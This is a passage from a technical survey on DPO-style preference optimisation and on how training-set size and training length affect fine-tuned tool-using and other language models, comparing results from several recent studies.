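With $\beta = 0.5$ this is 0.25 at the start and 0.024 at a margin of 6. It shrinks but never reaches zero, so the loss has no minimum at any finite margin, and at the optimum the dispreferred output has probability zero. This is true for every $\beta$, even though $\beta$ is supposed to keep the model near the reference. A larger $\beta$ only makes the gradient shrink faster as the margin grows.

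The optimal margin is finite if the preferences are mixed. If $y_w$ wins 80% of comparisons, the optimal margin satisfies $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 0.8$, which gives $\Delta \approx 2.8$ for $\beta = 0.5$. But a small sample may contain only wins. $y_w$ wins all of three comparisons with probability $0.8^3$, or 51%, and all of ten with probability 11%. More data helps here, because further comparisons of the same two outputs make it more likely that the sample includes a loss for $y_w$.

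ToolBench's preference data grows differently, because each new search tree adds new contexts and each comparison normally occurs once, with one winner. Nearly every preference would still have looked certain no matter how many trees Chen and colleagues had added.

The remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose is IPO (identity preference optimisation), which gives the margin a target. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) writes its loss in a form equivalent to

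$$\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the target margin is 1. The margin of 6 in the opening example would have a loss of 25, compared with 1 at the start of training, so IPO would reduce the margin towards the target. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that IPO avoided overfitting in a small artificial choice problem where DPO was prone to it.

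IPO still controls only the difference between the two steps' log-probabilities, though. If the preferred step's log-probability falls from −10 to −14 and the dispreferred step's falls from −10 to −15, the IPO loss is exactly zero, even though the preferred step is again at 2% of its former probability.

### Outputs that the pairs don't cover

A fixed set of pairs contains information about the outputs in it. As training changes the model, the model may start to produce outputs that nobody has compared with anything. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse this problem as one of coverage. The reference model covers the possible outputs if, for every model that training could produce,

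$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for all contexts and outputs, with a constant $C$ that isn't too large. They prove that DPO needs this condition to guarantee a good result.

Their counterexample has three outputs, and the reference model produces only the first two. Suppose the rewards DPO has learned for those two are both too low by 0.1. With $\beta = 0.5$, their probabilities are then $e^{-0.1/0.5} \approx 0.82$ times what they should be. The missing 18% has to go to the third output, which could be terrible. No preference pair contains that output, so the loss is unaffected. IPO can fail in the same way.

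Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model only needs the reference to cover the models close to it, provided the rewards are bounded. This weaker condition is enough because the training samples the current model's own outputs and penalises them for drifting from the reference, whereas DPO's only penalty is implicit in the recorded pairs.

Real language models give every string some probability, so the constant $C$ is finite for them, but it can be very large. Moving probability to outputs outside the data can also improve the model. Song and colleagues give an example in which the best output is missing from the data, and DPO can correctly raise its probability while lowering the probabilities of both recorded outputs. This depends on how the model's features relate the outputs.

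Song and colleagues tested a fix called HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation). It keeps the DPO loss but also samples from the current model during training and uses those samples to penalise the model's KL divergence from the reference model. The samples need no preference labels. The researchers trained two Pythia models for one epoch on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries, and had GPT-4 judge the results. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

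| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 from 26.0 to 28.4 but lowered its score on another, MT-Bench, from 8.10 to 7.75. With HyPO, the model scored 30.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 8.09 on MT-Bench.

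They also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model for five epochs and measured its divergence from the reference on 300 validation examples. The model drifted further with DPO than with HyPO, which is evidence that DPO's implicit penalty constrains the model only weakly on new prompts. The experiment tracked only divergence, so it doesn't show whether the summaries got worse with each epoch.

### Over-optimisation within a single epoch

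Rafailov and colleagues ran the closest thing to a size sweep for DPO. They looked for over-optimisation, where a language model's measured reward keeps rising but its real quality stops improving or falls, in methods that train directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had earlier studied the same pattern in training with a separate reward model.

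They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR summaries, then trained them for one epoch on 92,000 preference pairs. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries of 256 new posts.

With small values of $\beta$, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after about a quarter of the epoch and then got worse, while the divergence from the reference kept growing. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO held up better than the others, and at the largest size it showed little or no decline. Across runs, a curve of the form

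$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

described the win rates well, with $a$ and $b$ fitted to the data. It rises until $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and falls after that.

A quarter of the epoch is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates at a batch size of 128. Training used no pair more than once, so apart from the learning-rate schedule, the checkpoint at that point is equivalent to one trained on a random quarter of the data. With the SFT stage fixed, more pairs therefore helped up to roughly 23,000 and hurt afterwards.

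This decline occurred even though the test posts came from the same dataset as the training posts. It would be easy to miss, because for DPO neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs had much relation to the win rate. A developer who chose the number of pairs by validation loss could pick a model whose win rate had already fallen well below its peak, even with no overlap between the training and validation data. Judging the outputs the model generates for the validation requests would reveal the problem.

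### Preference pairs for tool calls

Two studies from 2025 applied DPO to tool use with different kinds of preference pairs. Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a calculator, a Wikipedia search and a translator. They collected questions that the model answered correctly with tools and wrongly without them, and used the correct attempt as the preferred one in each pair. They then ran DPO for three epochs, either on the whole conversation or only on the model's first response.

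| Accuracy on validation questions | TriviaQA | GSM8K | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available, no fine-tuning | 75.8% | 64.2% | 38.9% | 34.2% |
| DPO on whole conversations | 74.5% | 62.2% | 38.4% | 34.6% |
| DPO on single responses | 75.4% | 62.9% | 37.8% | 35.1% |

DPO on whole conversations lowered three of the four scores. DPO on single responses scored higher than DPO on whole conversations on three datasets and lower on NQ-Open. These four differences are all under one point, and each dataset has 650 to 1,000 questions, so chance could easily explain them.

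The explanation Luo and colleagues suggest is still sensible. The loss on a whole conversation includes the text that the tools returned, so the model is partly trained to make that text, such as a Wikipedia article, more probable. Using only the first response removes that text, but then the model isn't trained to answer from what a tool returns. TP-LLaMA avoids both problems because its pairs compare single steps from any point in the trajectory.

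Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TTPA*, build preference pairs from tool calls the model almost made. As the model writes a call, they look for positions where the second most probable token is almost as probable as the first, and they branch there to get alternative calls. They score the calls by deducting points for errors such as a wrong tool name or argument value, and the scores determine which call is preferred. They then train the model on these pairs with standard DPO.

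Training on 8,550 preference pairs involving 114 APIs raised the pass rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 50.0% to 86.0% on ToolBench's single-tool tasks with new instructions, and from 54.5% to 85.0% on those with new tools. When irrelevant tools from other categories were added to the new-tool tasks, the original model scored 44.5% and the trained one 83.5%.

That is almost the same number of pairs as in the chosen TP-LLaMA setting, and Huang and colleagues also got a large gain. Their pairs have better coverage in one respect, because the dispreferred calls are mistakes that this particular model was about to make. But two calls that differ in one argument are about as similar as a pair can be, which makes displacement more likely according to Razin and colleagues' theory. The gain suggests that any displacement was mostly harmless here, though it doesn't show what 40,000 such pairs would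 do.

### What one epoch of DPO could have done to TP-LLaMA

In a single epoch, each pair contributes to only one update, and a model normally needs many passes to memorise individual pairs and drive their margins towards infinity. But margins can also grow when thousands of different pairs teach the same preference. For instance, many of ToolBench's dispreferred steps may repeat an earlier call. A model trained on them might learn to avoid repeats so strongly that it never retries a function after a temporary error.

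Displacement and poor coverage can each begin with the first update, so neither requires repeated passes. ChatGPT wrote both steps in every pair, so the pairs contain few of the mistakes that a seven-billion-parameter model makes by itself.

The larger TP-LLaMA run was also long compared with the summary experiments. If both used the usual kind of optimiser, where the size of an update depends mainly on the learning rate, then multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate gives a crude measure of how far a run can move the model. Rafailov and colleagues made about 720 updates at a peak rate of $0.5 \times 10^{-6}$. The larger TP-LLaMA run made about 5,150 at $10^{-6}$, so its product is about 14 times as large. Over-optimisation is possible in a run of that length.

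However, the chosen setting comes to about three times as much by the same measure, and it worked well. TP-LLaMA's $\beta$ of 0.5 is fairly high, which should delay the decline, and results from summarising Reddit posts may not apply to tool calls. The larger run also started from a different reference model, which had been given four times as much SFT. If that SFT had already damaged the model, staying close to the reference would have preserved the damage.

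Researchers could check for these effects without running any tools. They would take contexts from new search trees, measure the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred steps under the models before and after DPO, and sample each model's next step. A fall in the preferred steps' probability would mean little by itself, but if the sampled steps gave up or called nonexistent functions more often after DPO, training would have shifted probability to worse outputs.

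## Size sweeps on tool-using models

At least six studies from 2025 and 2026 trained tool-using models on sets of different sizes. In three of them the largest set did worse than a smaller one, and in the other three it mostly did better. None of the six combines SFT with DPO, so none closely replicates the TP-LLaMA sweep, which showed a 25-point drop on G3-Ins. But they cover enough models, training methods and tests to check which differences accompany a drop.

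### Sweeps in which a larger set did worse

*ToolGrad* (Zhou, Uehara and colleagues, 2025) reversed ToolBench's order by generating the tool calls before the request. In each of ten rounds, its generator takes 50 ToolBench functions, tries up to three of them and adds the most useful successful call to a set of chains. A language model then writes a request that those calls would answer.

The researchers used SFT to train Gemma-3-4B, a four-billion-parameter Google model, on 100, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 of these samples. They tested each model on the single-turn part of BFCL, which is OOD because its tools hardly overlap with ToolBench's, although they had formatted their samples to match BFCL's kind of task. As the training set grew, the score rose and then fell, but every trained model still beat the untrained one. The 500-sample model beat it by 8.0 points, so going from 500 samples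 to any larger set lowered the score by less than that.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared only two sizes in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. Their benchmark, When2Tool, tests whether a model calls a tool when it needs one and answers directly when it doesn't. For example, most models can multiply 235 by 48 unaided but need a tool to multiply two numbers in the trillions. They built the training examples from the model's own attempts. If the model solved a task without tools, its direct answer became the target. Otherwise, the target was its attempt with tools.

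On 2,250 test tasks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 89.2% before training, 91.3% after SFT on 900 examples and 90.0% after SFT on 6,000. Training only LoRA matrices on the 6,000 examples gave 89.6%. The test tasks come from the same 15 simulated environments as the 900 examples, so the test is in-distribution for at least the smaller set.

The 1.3-point fall is larger than the standard deviations over three runs, which are 0.1 to 0.3 points. But the runs seem to be repeated tests of the same trained models, so they don't show how much the score would vary if the models were trained again. The choice of test tasks adds a standard error of up to 0.9 points to the fall. Sun and colleagues also don't specify where the additional examples came from or how many epochs the larger run lasted, so the fall could be due to a different kind of example or to longer training.

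The third fall occurred in a model that judges tool calls instead of making them. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model called ToolRM, which reads a conversation and two candidate responses and picks the better one. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with GRPO for one epoch on 10,000 to 40,000 pairs. The model did best with 30,000 pairs and worse with 40,000. With 30,000, it picked the right response in 71.9% of 2,983 test comparisons, up from 57.6% before training. The test is out of distribution because its comparisons use BFCL tasks, which the researchers kept out of the training data.

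### Sweeps in which a larger set did better

The widest sweep is in *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They generated office tasks with supporting files, such as comparing the costs of four carton suppliers over three years, and used a stronger model's trajectories on these tasks as the SFT data. The stronger model was GLM-5.3. In the main sweep, they trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on nested sets of 2,000 to 110,000 tasks for four epochs each.

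The researchers tested the models on GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations, with three attempts per task. A judge model compared each result with those of two reference models, and the researchers converted the outcomes into Elo ratings. The difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other, and the last column below is calculated from these ratings.

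| Training tasks | Elo | Gain per 1,000 added tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 879 | |
| 5,000 | 1326 | 89 |
| 30,000 | 1483 | 6.3 |
| 75,000 | 1552 | 1.5 |
| 110,000 | 1565 | 0.4 |

After the first 5,000 tasks, the model would beat the untrained one about 93% of the time, but the model trained on all 110,000 would beat the one trained on 75,000 only about 52% of the time. The 95% interval for the final rating is 1539 to 1589, so the rating may have been flat from 75,000 tasks onwards. On another benchmark, JobBench, the score still rose from 58.8 with 50,000 tasks to 62.4 with 110,000.

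The amount of training data also changed how many turns the model took per task. Before training it averaged 25. With 2,000 training tasks the average rose to 163, and 22% of attempts reached the limit of 250 turns. With 110,000 tasks the average was 86, and only 2.7% of attempts reached the limit. The small training set made the model take too many turns and the larger one mostly corrected this, which is the opposite of what one would expect if more SFT simply made the model more specialised.

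In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of training environments, here simulated services with their own databases and functions. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50, 75 and 85 environments, using SFT followed by GRPO, and tested them on the multi-turn part of BFCL, which is OOD. All three models improved with each increase in the number of environments. Training on all 85 raised the smallest model's score from 16.8% to 28.4%, the middle one's from 33.5% to 48.5%, and the largest one's from 41.3% to 49.0%.

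Xu and colleagues see diminishing returns in their curve because the step from 50 to 75 environments produced a larger gain than the step from 75 to 85. But a constant gain per environment would have produced the same pattern, since the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten.

Only Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller (2025), in *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents*, varied the number of tasks and the number of tools separately. Their program, RandomWorld, generates tools with specified input and output types, chains them together and uses a language model to describe each chain as a request. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for one epoch on 12,000 tasks using 556 tools, then repeated this with a quarter of the tasks, a quarter of the tools, and a quarter of both.

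| Tools | Tasks | RandomWorld test | ToolQA-Easy | ToolQA-Hard | NESTFUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 10.9% | 25.8% | 1.1% | 28% |
| All | All | 53.6% | 24.3% | 6.3% | 30% |
| All | A quarter | 34.8% | 25.0% | 5.6% | 29% |
| A quarter | All | 52.9% | 23.1% | 7.3% | 30% |
| A quarter | A quarter | 29.7% | 24.6% | 5.9% | 29% |

The RandomWorld test has 276 tasks, which use 75 new tools from the same generator. ToolQA and NESTFUL come from other research groups and are further from the training data. ToolQA is a question-answering benchmark with twelve tools, and NESTFUL requires nested function calls for maths and coding.

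Training with fewer tools raised the ToolQA-Hard score from 6.3% to 7.3%. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that training on a wide range of tools may not help on a benchmark with only twelve. That is possible, but the difference is about seven questions out of 730, less than one standard error.

### The six sweeps side by side

| Study | Model and training | Sizes | Test | Repeats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
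| Zhou and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B, SFT with LoRA, 3 epochs | 100 to 2,000 samples | BFCL single-turn, OOD (new tools) | None reported | Rises, then falls |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, SFT | 900 and 6,000 examples | When2Tool, in-distribution | Three runs | Falls from 91.3% to 90.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Thinking as a reward model, GRPO, 1 epoch | 10,000 to 40,000 pairs | Comparisons from BFCL, OOD | None reported | Best at 30,000 |
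| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, SFT, 4 epochs | 2,000 to 110,000 tasks | GDPval, OOD in the source of the tasks but with mostly familiar tools | Three attempts per task | Rises to 1565 Elo, with strongly diminishing returns |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, SFT then GRPO | 50, 75 and 85 environments | BFCL multi-turn, OOD | Same sweep on three models | Rises at each step |
| Sullivan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO with LoRA, 1 epoch | 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, about 140 and 556 tools | RandomWorld (new tools), ToolQA and NESTFUL, all OOD | None reported | More tasks help on RandomWorld and change little elsewhere |

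### Repetition and falling complexity

Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall in performance to repetition. Their generator makes each sample independently, so it keeps producing similar tool uses. They observed this repetition in a separate experiment with 500 samples that varied the number of rounds per sample, but they didn't measure how it changed across the five training-set sizes.

If the samples are independent, repetition explains a plateau better than a fall. If the generator has 1,000 equally likely patterns of tool use, a set of 500 samples contains about 390 different patterns, and a set of 2,000 contains about 860. Each pattern that appears does so an average of 1.3 times in the smaller set and 2.3 times in the larger one. But the larger set has more than twice as many patterns, and each pattern's expected share of the set is the same. Repetition should therefore make the gains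 from extra data smaller, and something else has to make the model worse.

Extra passes over the same patterns could make a model generalise worse through memorisation, although Kopiczko and colleagues found that many passes over a small set of maths solutions helped. The kind of task could also matter. Most of Zhou and colleagues' samples require several calls to different tools at once. On BFCL's synthetic tasks of this kind, the model trained on 500 samples scored 65.0%, compared with 36.0% for the untrained model. On tasks where the model has to choose one tool and call it once, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 86.5%. That is a difference of only about three tasks, so it may be chance. But if longer training makes the model add unnecessary calls, this score should keep falling as the training set grows. A breakdown by task type at each size would show whether it does.

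There is better evidence that complexity falls as the training set grows. Li and colleagues score a pair's complexity by adding up the tool calls and arguments in the correct response, so a response with two calls of three arguments each scores eight. They group the candidate pairs by source dataset and by how much the two responses differ in quality, then take the most complex pairs in each group first, so a larger set has to include simpler pairs.

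They also compared two sets of 30,000 pairs, one picked by this method and one picked at random. The random set had a lower average complexity (4.43 instead of 5.83) and gave lower accuracy (67.2% instead of 71.9%). The number of pairs and the length of training were the same, so the choice of pairs probably caused the loss. Complexity may not be the only reason, because random picking also makes the mix of sources less balanced. The size sweep has the same problem, because small groups run out first and the extra pairs in a larger set then come from the big ones.

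But complexity can't explain every case. The ToolGrad and TP-LLaMA sets were apparently random draws, so their average example should have stayed about as complex as before.

### Tasks, tools and environments

A shortage of distinct tools doesn't explain the falls either. On the RandomWorld test, the model solved about two fewer of the 276 tasks when the number of training tools was cut to a quarter, and about 52 fewer when the number of training tasks was cut to a quarter. When training tasks were already scarce, having fewer tools reduced the number solved by another 14, but that difference is only 1.3 standard errors.

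Zeng and colleagues' model improved as the number of tasks grew, even though its toolset stayed the same. GLM-5.3 recorded all its trajectories in one of two agent programs, each with a fixed set of tools for jobs such as searching the web and running code. That improvement makes the EnvFactory result harder to interpret, because removing environments presumably also removed the trajectories recorded in them. The gain from 50 to 85 environments may come from more varied tools or simply from more trajectories.

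Counts from different sources are even less informative. Xu and colleagues compared models trained on their own collection, EnvFactory (85 environments, 2,575 tasks), with models trained on AWM (526 environments, 3,315 tasks) and EnvScaler (191 environments, 11,572 tasks). On the multi-turn part of BFCL, the 4B model scored 40.8% after training on AWM, 45.0% after EnvScaler and 48.5% after EnvFactory. The 8B model scored higher after EnvScaler (51.9%) than after EnvFactory (49.0%).

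Zeng and colleagues give a cleaner example of how much the source of the trajectories matters. With 30,000 tasks, replacing GLM-5.3's trajectories with a weaker model's on the same tasks lowered the rating from 1483 to 1248. That loss is almost three times the gain from adding the next 80,000 tasks.

### Training method and model size

Two of the falls in performance happened with SFT and one with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The gains came from SFT, GRPO and the two in sequence. None of these studies ran a size sweep on the same data with both methods.

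Sullivan and colleagues compared SFT and GRPO at a single data size, using all 12,000 tasks. SFT raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on the RandomWorld test from 48.3% to 85.5%, but its score on ToolQA-Easy fell from 23.6% to 8.6%. With GRPO, the same model scored 72.1% on RandomWorld and 25.1% on ToolQA-Easy. This looks like a clear case of SFT causing specialisation, and early stopping on a held-out validation set didn't prevent it.

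Yet Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed no such collapse. SFT raised its ToolQA-Easy score from 25.8% to 30.7%, while GRPO lowered it slightly to 24.3%. The SFT runs also used a learning rate ten times as high as the GRPO runs and lasted four or six epochs instead of one. The choice of method matters for some models, but we can't tell from this comparison whether it determines what happens when the training set grows.

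All three falls occurred in models with about four billion parameters, but this is weak evidence that small models are more vulnerable, because Xu and colleagues' 1.7B and 4B models improved at every step, as did Zeng and colleagues' 4B model. Going from 30,000 to 110,000 tasks added about 168 Elo points for Zeng and colleagues' 4B model, compared with 82 for the 35B-A3B model and about 38 for a 27B model. The 4B model may have gained the most because it had the most left to learn.

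Small models may still lose more when the training data don't suit the test. After training on EnvScaler, the 1.7B model's accuracy on BFCL's single-turn part fell from 79.5% to 60.4%. The 4B model lost only 1.5 points and the 8B model gained 0.4. Laskar and colleagues saw a similar contrast between their smallest and largest models. Neither comparison varied the amount of data, so a smaller set might have done just as much damage.

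### Distance of the test

The RandomWorld results fit the idea that extra data helps less on more distant tests. Increasing the training set from 3,000 to 12,000 tasks, with all the tools, raised the score by 18.8 points on RandomWorld's own test and by one point on NESTFUL. It lowered the score on ToolQA-Easy by 0.7 points, which is well within chance. The same two models were used for all three tests, so differences in training can't explain why the effect varied between tests. However, the results don't show a reliable loss on any of them.

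Xu and colleagues' results on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, are closer to a loss. Their training data covers seven domains, including commerce but not telecommunications.

| Model | Retail: untrained | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO | Telecom: untrained | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.0% | 20.2% | 16.7% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 16.7% |
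| Qwen3-4B | 38.6% | 47.4% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 4.4% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0% | 43.9% | 43.9% | 21.9% | 12.3% | 13.2% |

After SFT, all three models did better on retail and worse on telecom. Each telecom drop was roughly two to two and a half standard errors, and GRPO reversed part of it. The pattern resembles the out-of-distribution forgetting that Jin and colleagues described. But the 4B and 8B models trained on AWM gained about four points on telecom, so training on simulated environments doesn't have to lower telecom scores. These results compare trained with untrained models, so they don't show whether telecom scores would have fallen less with 50 environments than with 85.

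Across the six sweeps, a test's distance from the training data does not by itself predict whether more data helps or hurts. Sun and colleagues found a fall on an in-distribution test, while Xu and colleagues found steady gains on an out-of-distribution one. The two results are hard to compare, because the fall is a change of 1.3 points between two sets that may differ in kind, and the gains come from a sweep in which the number of environments and the amount of training varied together.

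### Training length

ToolGrad, ToolRM, RandomWorld and WorkFactory all kept the number of epochs fixed, so larger training sets also meant more training updates. Updates increased fourfold in ToolRM and RandomWorld, twentyfold in ToolGrad and about 55-fold in WorkFactory. None of these studies included a version with the number of updates held equal, as a sound sweep would.

The number of updates affects the gains from more data as much as the falls. The RandomWorld model trained on a quarter of the tasks (3,000) received about 94 updates instead of 375, so some of its 18.8-point deficit may come from stopping too soon. Training for four epochs on those tasks might have recovered part of it.

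Long training doesn't always do harm. WorkFactory's largest run made roughly 7,300 updates at a peak learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, assuming its trajectories filled the training sequences efficiently. Measured crudely as updates times learning rate, that is about four times as much SFT as in the larger TP-LLaMA setting, and the model kept improving or at worst levelled off. But it was a much newer and larger model, and it trained on over 100,000 different tasks.

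Separating the effect of longer training from that of added samples would take the least compute on ToolGrad. Training on 500 samples for 12 epochs takes as many updates as training on 2,000 samples for three. If the 500-sample model then scored as low as the 2,000-sample one, longer training would be enough to explain the fall. If it still scored higher, the added samples would more likely be the cause. Zhou and colleagues trained their 4B model on 500 samples in under two GPU-hours, so even several repeats of this comparison would take little compute.

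## Size sweeps in fine-tuning for other tasks

The tool-use sweeps did not establish whether performance fell because of new examples or longer training. Research on other tasks separates the two better, and several studies also measured what models lost outside their training tasks. The results seem to conflict at first, since accuracy peaked at only 240 examples in a study of factual questions, while 15,000 examples gave a lower loss than 5,000 every time in a study of business tasks.

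### Factual questions and the peak at 240 examples

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to answer short questions from memory. The training questions covered ten topics about places, such as where a person was born. The in-domain test had new questions on the same topics, and the out-of-domain test covered 14 other topics, such as who wrote a book.

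Before training, they measured how well each model already knew each fact. They wrote the fact as an unfinished sentence in 21 wordings, sampled ten completions of each and calculated the share that were correct. They then sorted the facts into five groups by this share and trained a separate model on each group. Training lasted one epoch with batches of eight, so each model saw each of its examples once. A set of 240 examples took 30 updates, and one of 1,920 took 240.

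The Llama 3 models did best with 240 examples and usually got worse with more. The Llama 2 models also declined after a peak, though not always at the same size. The largest loss in the paper, 13.7 points, is between 240 facts that Llama-3-8B got right a quarter to half of the time and 1,920 facts that it never got right, so both the number and the kind of examples changed. When both sets contained facts that it never got right, the loss was 8.9 points.

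The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy in per cent. These scores come from a later analysis that seems to use one model per setting, so they differ slightly from the averages.

| How often the model already knew the training facts | In-domain, 240 examples | In-domain, 1,920 | Out-of-domain, 240 | Out-of-domain, 1,920 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3 | 45.0 | 52.4 | 49.4 |
| Up to 25% | 58.0 | 52.4 | 51.7 | 52.4 |
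| 25–50% | 59.3 | 58.8 | 55.4 | 54.0 |
| 50–75% | 59.1 | 57.7 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| Over 75% | 54.0 | 55.2 | 50.7 | 51.7 |

The large losses are in-domain and come from unfamiliar facts. Out-of-domain scores changed by at most three points, and they should have fallen more if the models had specialised in facts about places at the expense of other topics. Most of the other differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. However, training on all the available facts in a group, at least 7,000 for this model, brought accuracy close to its lowest even when the model knew the facts well.

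The extra examples didn't teach many facts either. After training on 1,920 facts it had never got right, the model could answer only 17% of those questions. It also correctly answered 83% of the in-domain questions it had known well, compared with 93% for the model trained on well-known facts. Perhaps training a model on answers it has no basis for mainly teaches it to guess.

### Undoing some of the training

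Ye and colleagues attribute the decline to excessive parameter changes. They compared the fine-tuned and pretrained models' probabilities for the first token of answers that the pretrained model knew well. The KL divergence between them fell as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples and then rose, most steeply for the two least familiar groups. Accuracy fell as the divergence rose, which is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

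As a more direct test, they reset the parameters that had changed most to their pretrained values. For the model trained on 1,920 never-right facts, resetting 20% of the parameters raised in-domain accuracy from 45.0% to 54.8%. Resetting 60% reduced every model's accuracy to below 4%.

They conclude that up to 90% of the updates contributed nothing to the model's knowledge. That figure depends on measuring each change relative to the parameter's original value, so a small update to a parameter near zero counts as a large change. The 20% of parameters that they reset account for over 90% of the total relative change, but probably much less of the absolute change.

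The larger sets did teach the models something useful. With the best amount of resetting for each model, training on 1,920 facts from the middle group gave 62.2%, compared with 60.4% for 240 facts. For the best-known group, the scores were 58.7% with 1,920 facts and 54.7% with 240. Only the two least familiar groups still gave better scores with 240. All these scores are slightly inflated because the best amount of resetting was chosen using the test scores themselves.

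Resetting can't show whether the extra examples or the extra updates caused the harm. Training on 240 facts for eight epochs would have taken as many updates as the larger run, but Ye and colleagues didn't include that comparison.

### Fresh examples and repeated passes

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) compared fresh and repeated examples at equal training length. They work at the company Baseten and used data from four customers' tasks, which they call security, leasing, support and docs.

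In one-epoch runs, going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the validation loss of Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters by about 20% on leasing and 8% on security, with little difference between model sizes. As in most of the tool-use sweeps, models given more examples also trained for longer.

A second set of runs, on two 8B models and three of the tasks, kept the length of training equal, for example by comparing one pass over 10,000 examples with two passes over 5,000. The larger dataset gave a lower validation loss in all 12 such comparisons, by 16% on average.

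With 5,000 examples, validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose through eight epochs in every case, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. Longer training didn't help with 10,000 or 15,000 examples either, since four epochs always gave a higher loss than one or two.

A judge model scored answers to 200 test examples per task, and the scores held steady or rose up to eight epochs, so answer quality did not follow the loss. O'Neill and colleagues also measured general instruction-following with IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, such as returning an answer in JSON format. In about half the cases, the IFEval score fell with more epochs. The steepest fall was for Qwen3-8B on the support task, from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight.

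Training on one task also lowered the judged scores on the other three, by 0.05 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. These losses compare the longest runs with the untrained model, so they don't show whether training on 15,000 examples would lower the scores more than training on 5,000. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a larger average loss of 33.2 percentage points on general abilities. In one of its cases, fine-tuning raised accuracy on maths problems from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following the requested answer format.

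Repetition may not be the only cause of the decline in instruction-following. O'Neill and colleagues trained one model for eight epochs without lowering the learning rate towards the end. Its validation loss was almost the same as with the usual schedule (0.13 and 0.14), but its IFEval score was 0.15 instead of 0.39. Both models saw the same examples equally often, so the high learning rate late in training must have caused some of the decline.

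### When validation loss is a good guide

Validation loss ranked models well when the amount of training was fixed. O'Neill and colleagues compared 220 runs, each making one pass over 5,000 examples, with various learning rates and batch sizes. For a given model, dataset and type of fine-tuning, a lower loss usually went with a higher judged score. The rank correlations ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean a perfect match. The ranking failed on two datasets where the losses were all very close.

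In these runs, no model trained on the same example twice. A high loss usually meant that the model had learned the task poorly or that training had become unstable, and either problem also makes the answers worse. With repeated passes, the loss can also rise because the model assigns too much probability to one wording.

Suppose two wordings of an answer are equally good, and the validation examples use the first one 60% of the time. A model that gives the wordings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67. If further passes push the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05, the loss rises 83%, to 1.23. The model's most likely answer is still the first wording, so a judge would give it the same score. O'Neill and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits a rise in loss without a fall in quality.

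The judged scores also have a weakness, because the evaluator that gave them helped produce the training data. Baseten had a model draft an answer, had the evaluator criticise it, and revised the draft until it passed. A rising score therefore shows that a model got better at satisfying this evaluator, which could include learning its quirks. IFEval is useful here because it is independent of the evaluator.

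The refinement also limits what the fresh-example results can show. O'Neill and colleagues point out that their data avoid the situation in which adding noisier examples eventually hurts. The evidence that fresh examples help comes from validation loss, because they scored the larger-data models on only 50 examples per task, which gives a score near 0.5 a standard error of about 0.07.

### Table tasks and the learning rate

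Deng and Mihalcea (2025), in *Rethinking Table Instruction Tuning*, studied models that answer questions about tables. They first tested three table models that other groups had trained on between 20,000 and two million examples. On a table benchmark that none of them had trained on, each scored below its base model, and one fell from 33.4% to 18.4%.

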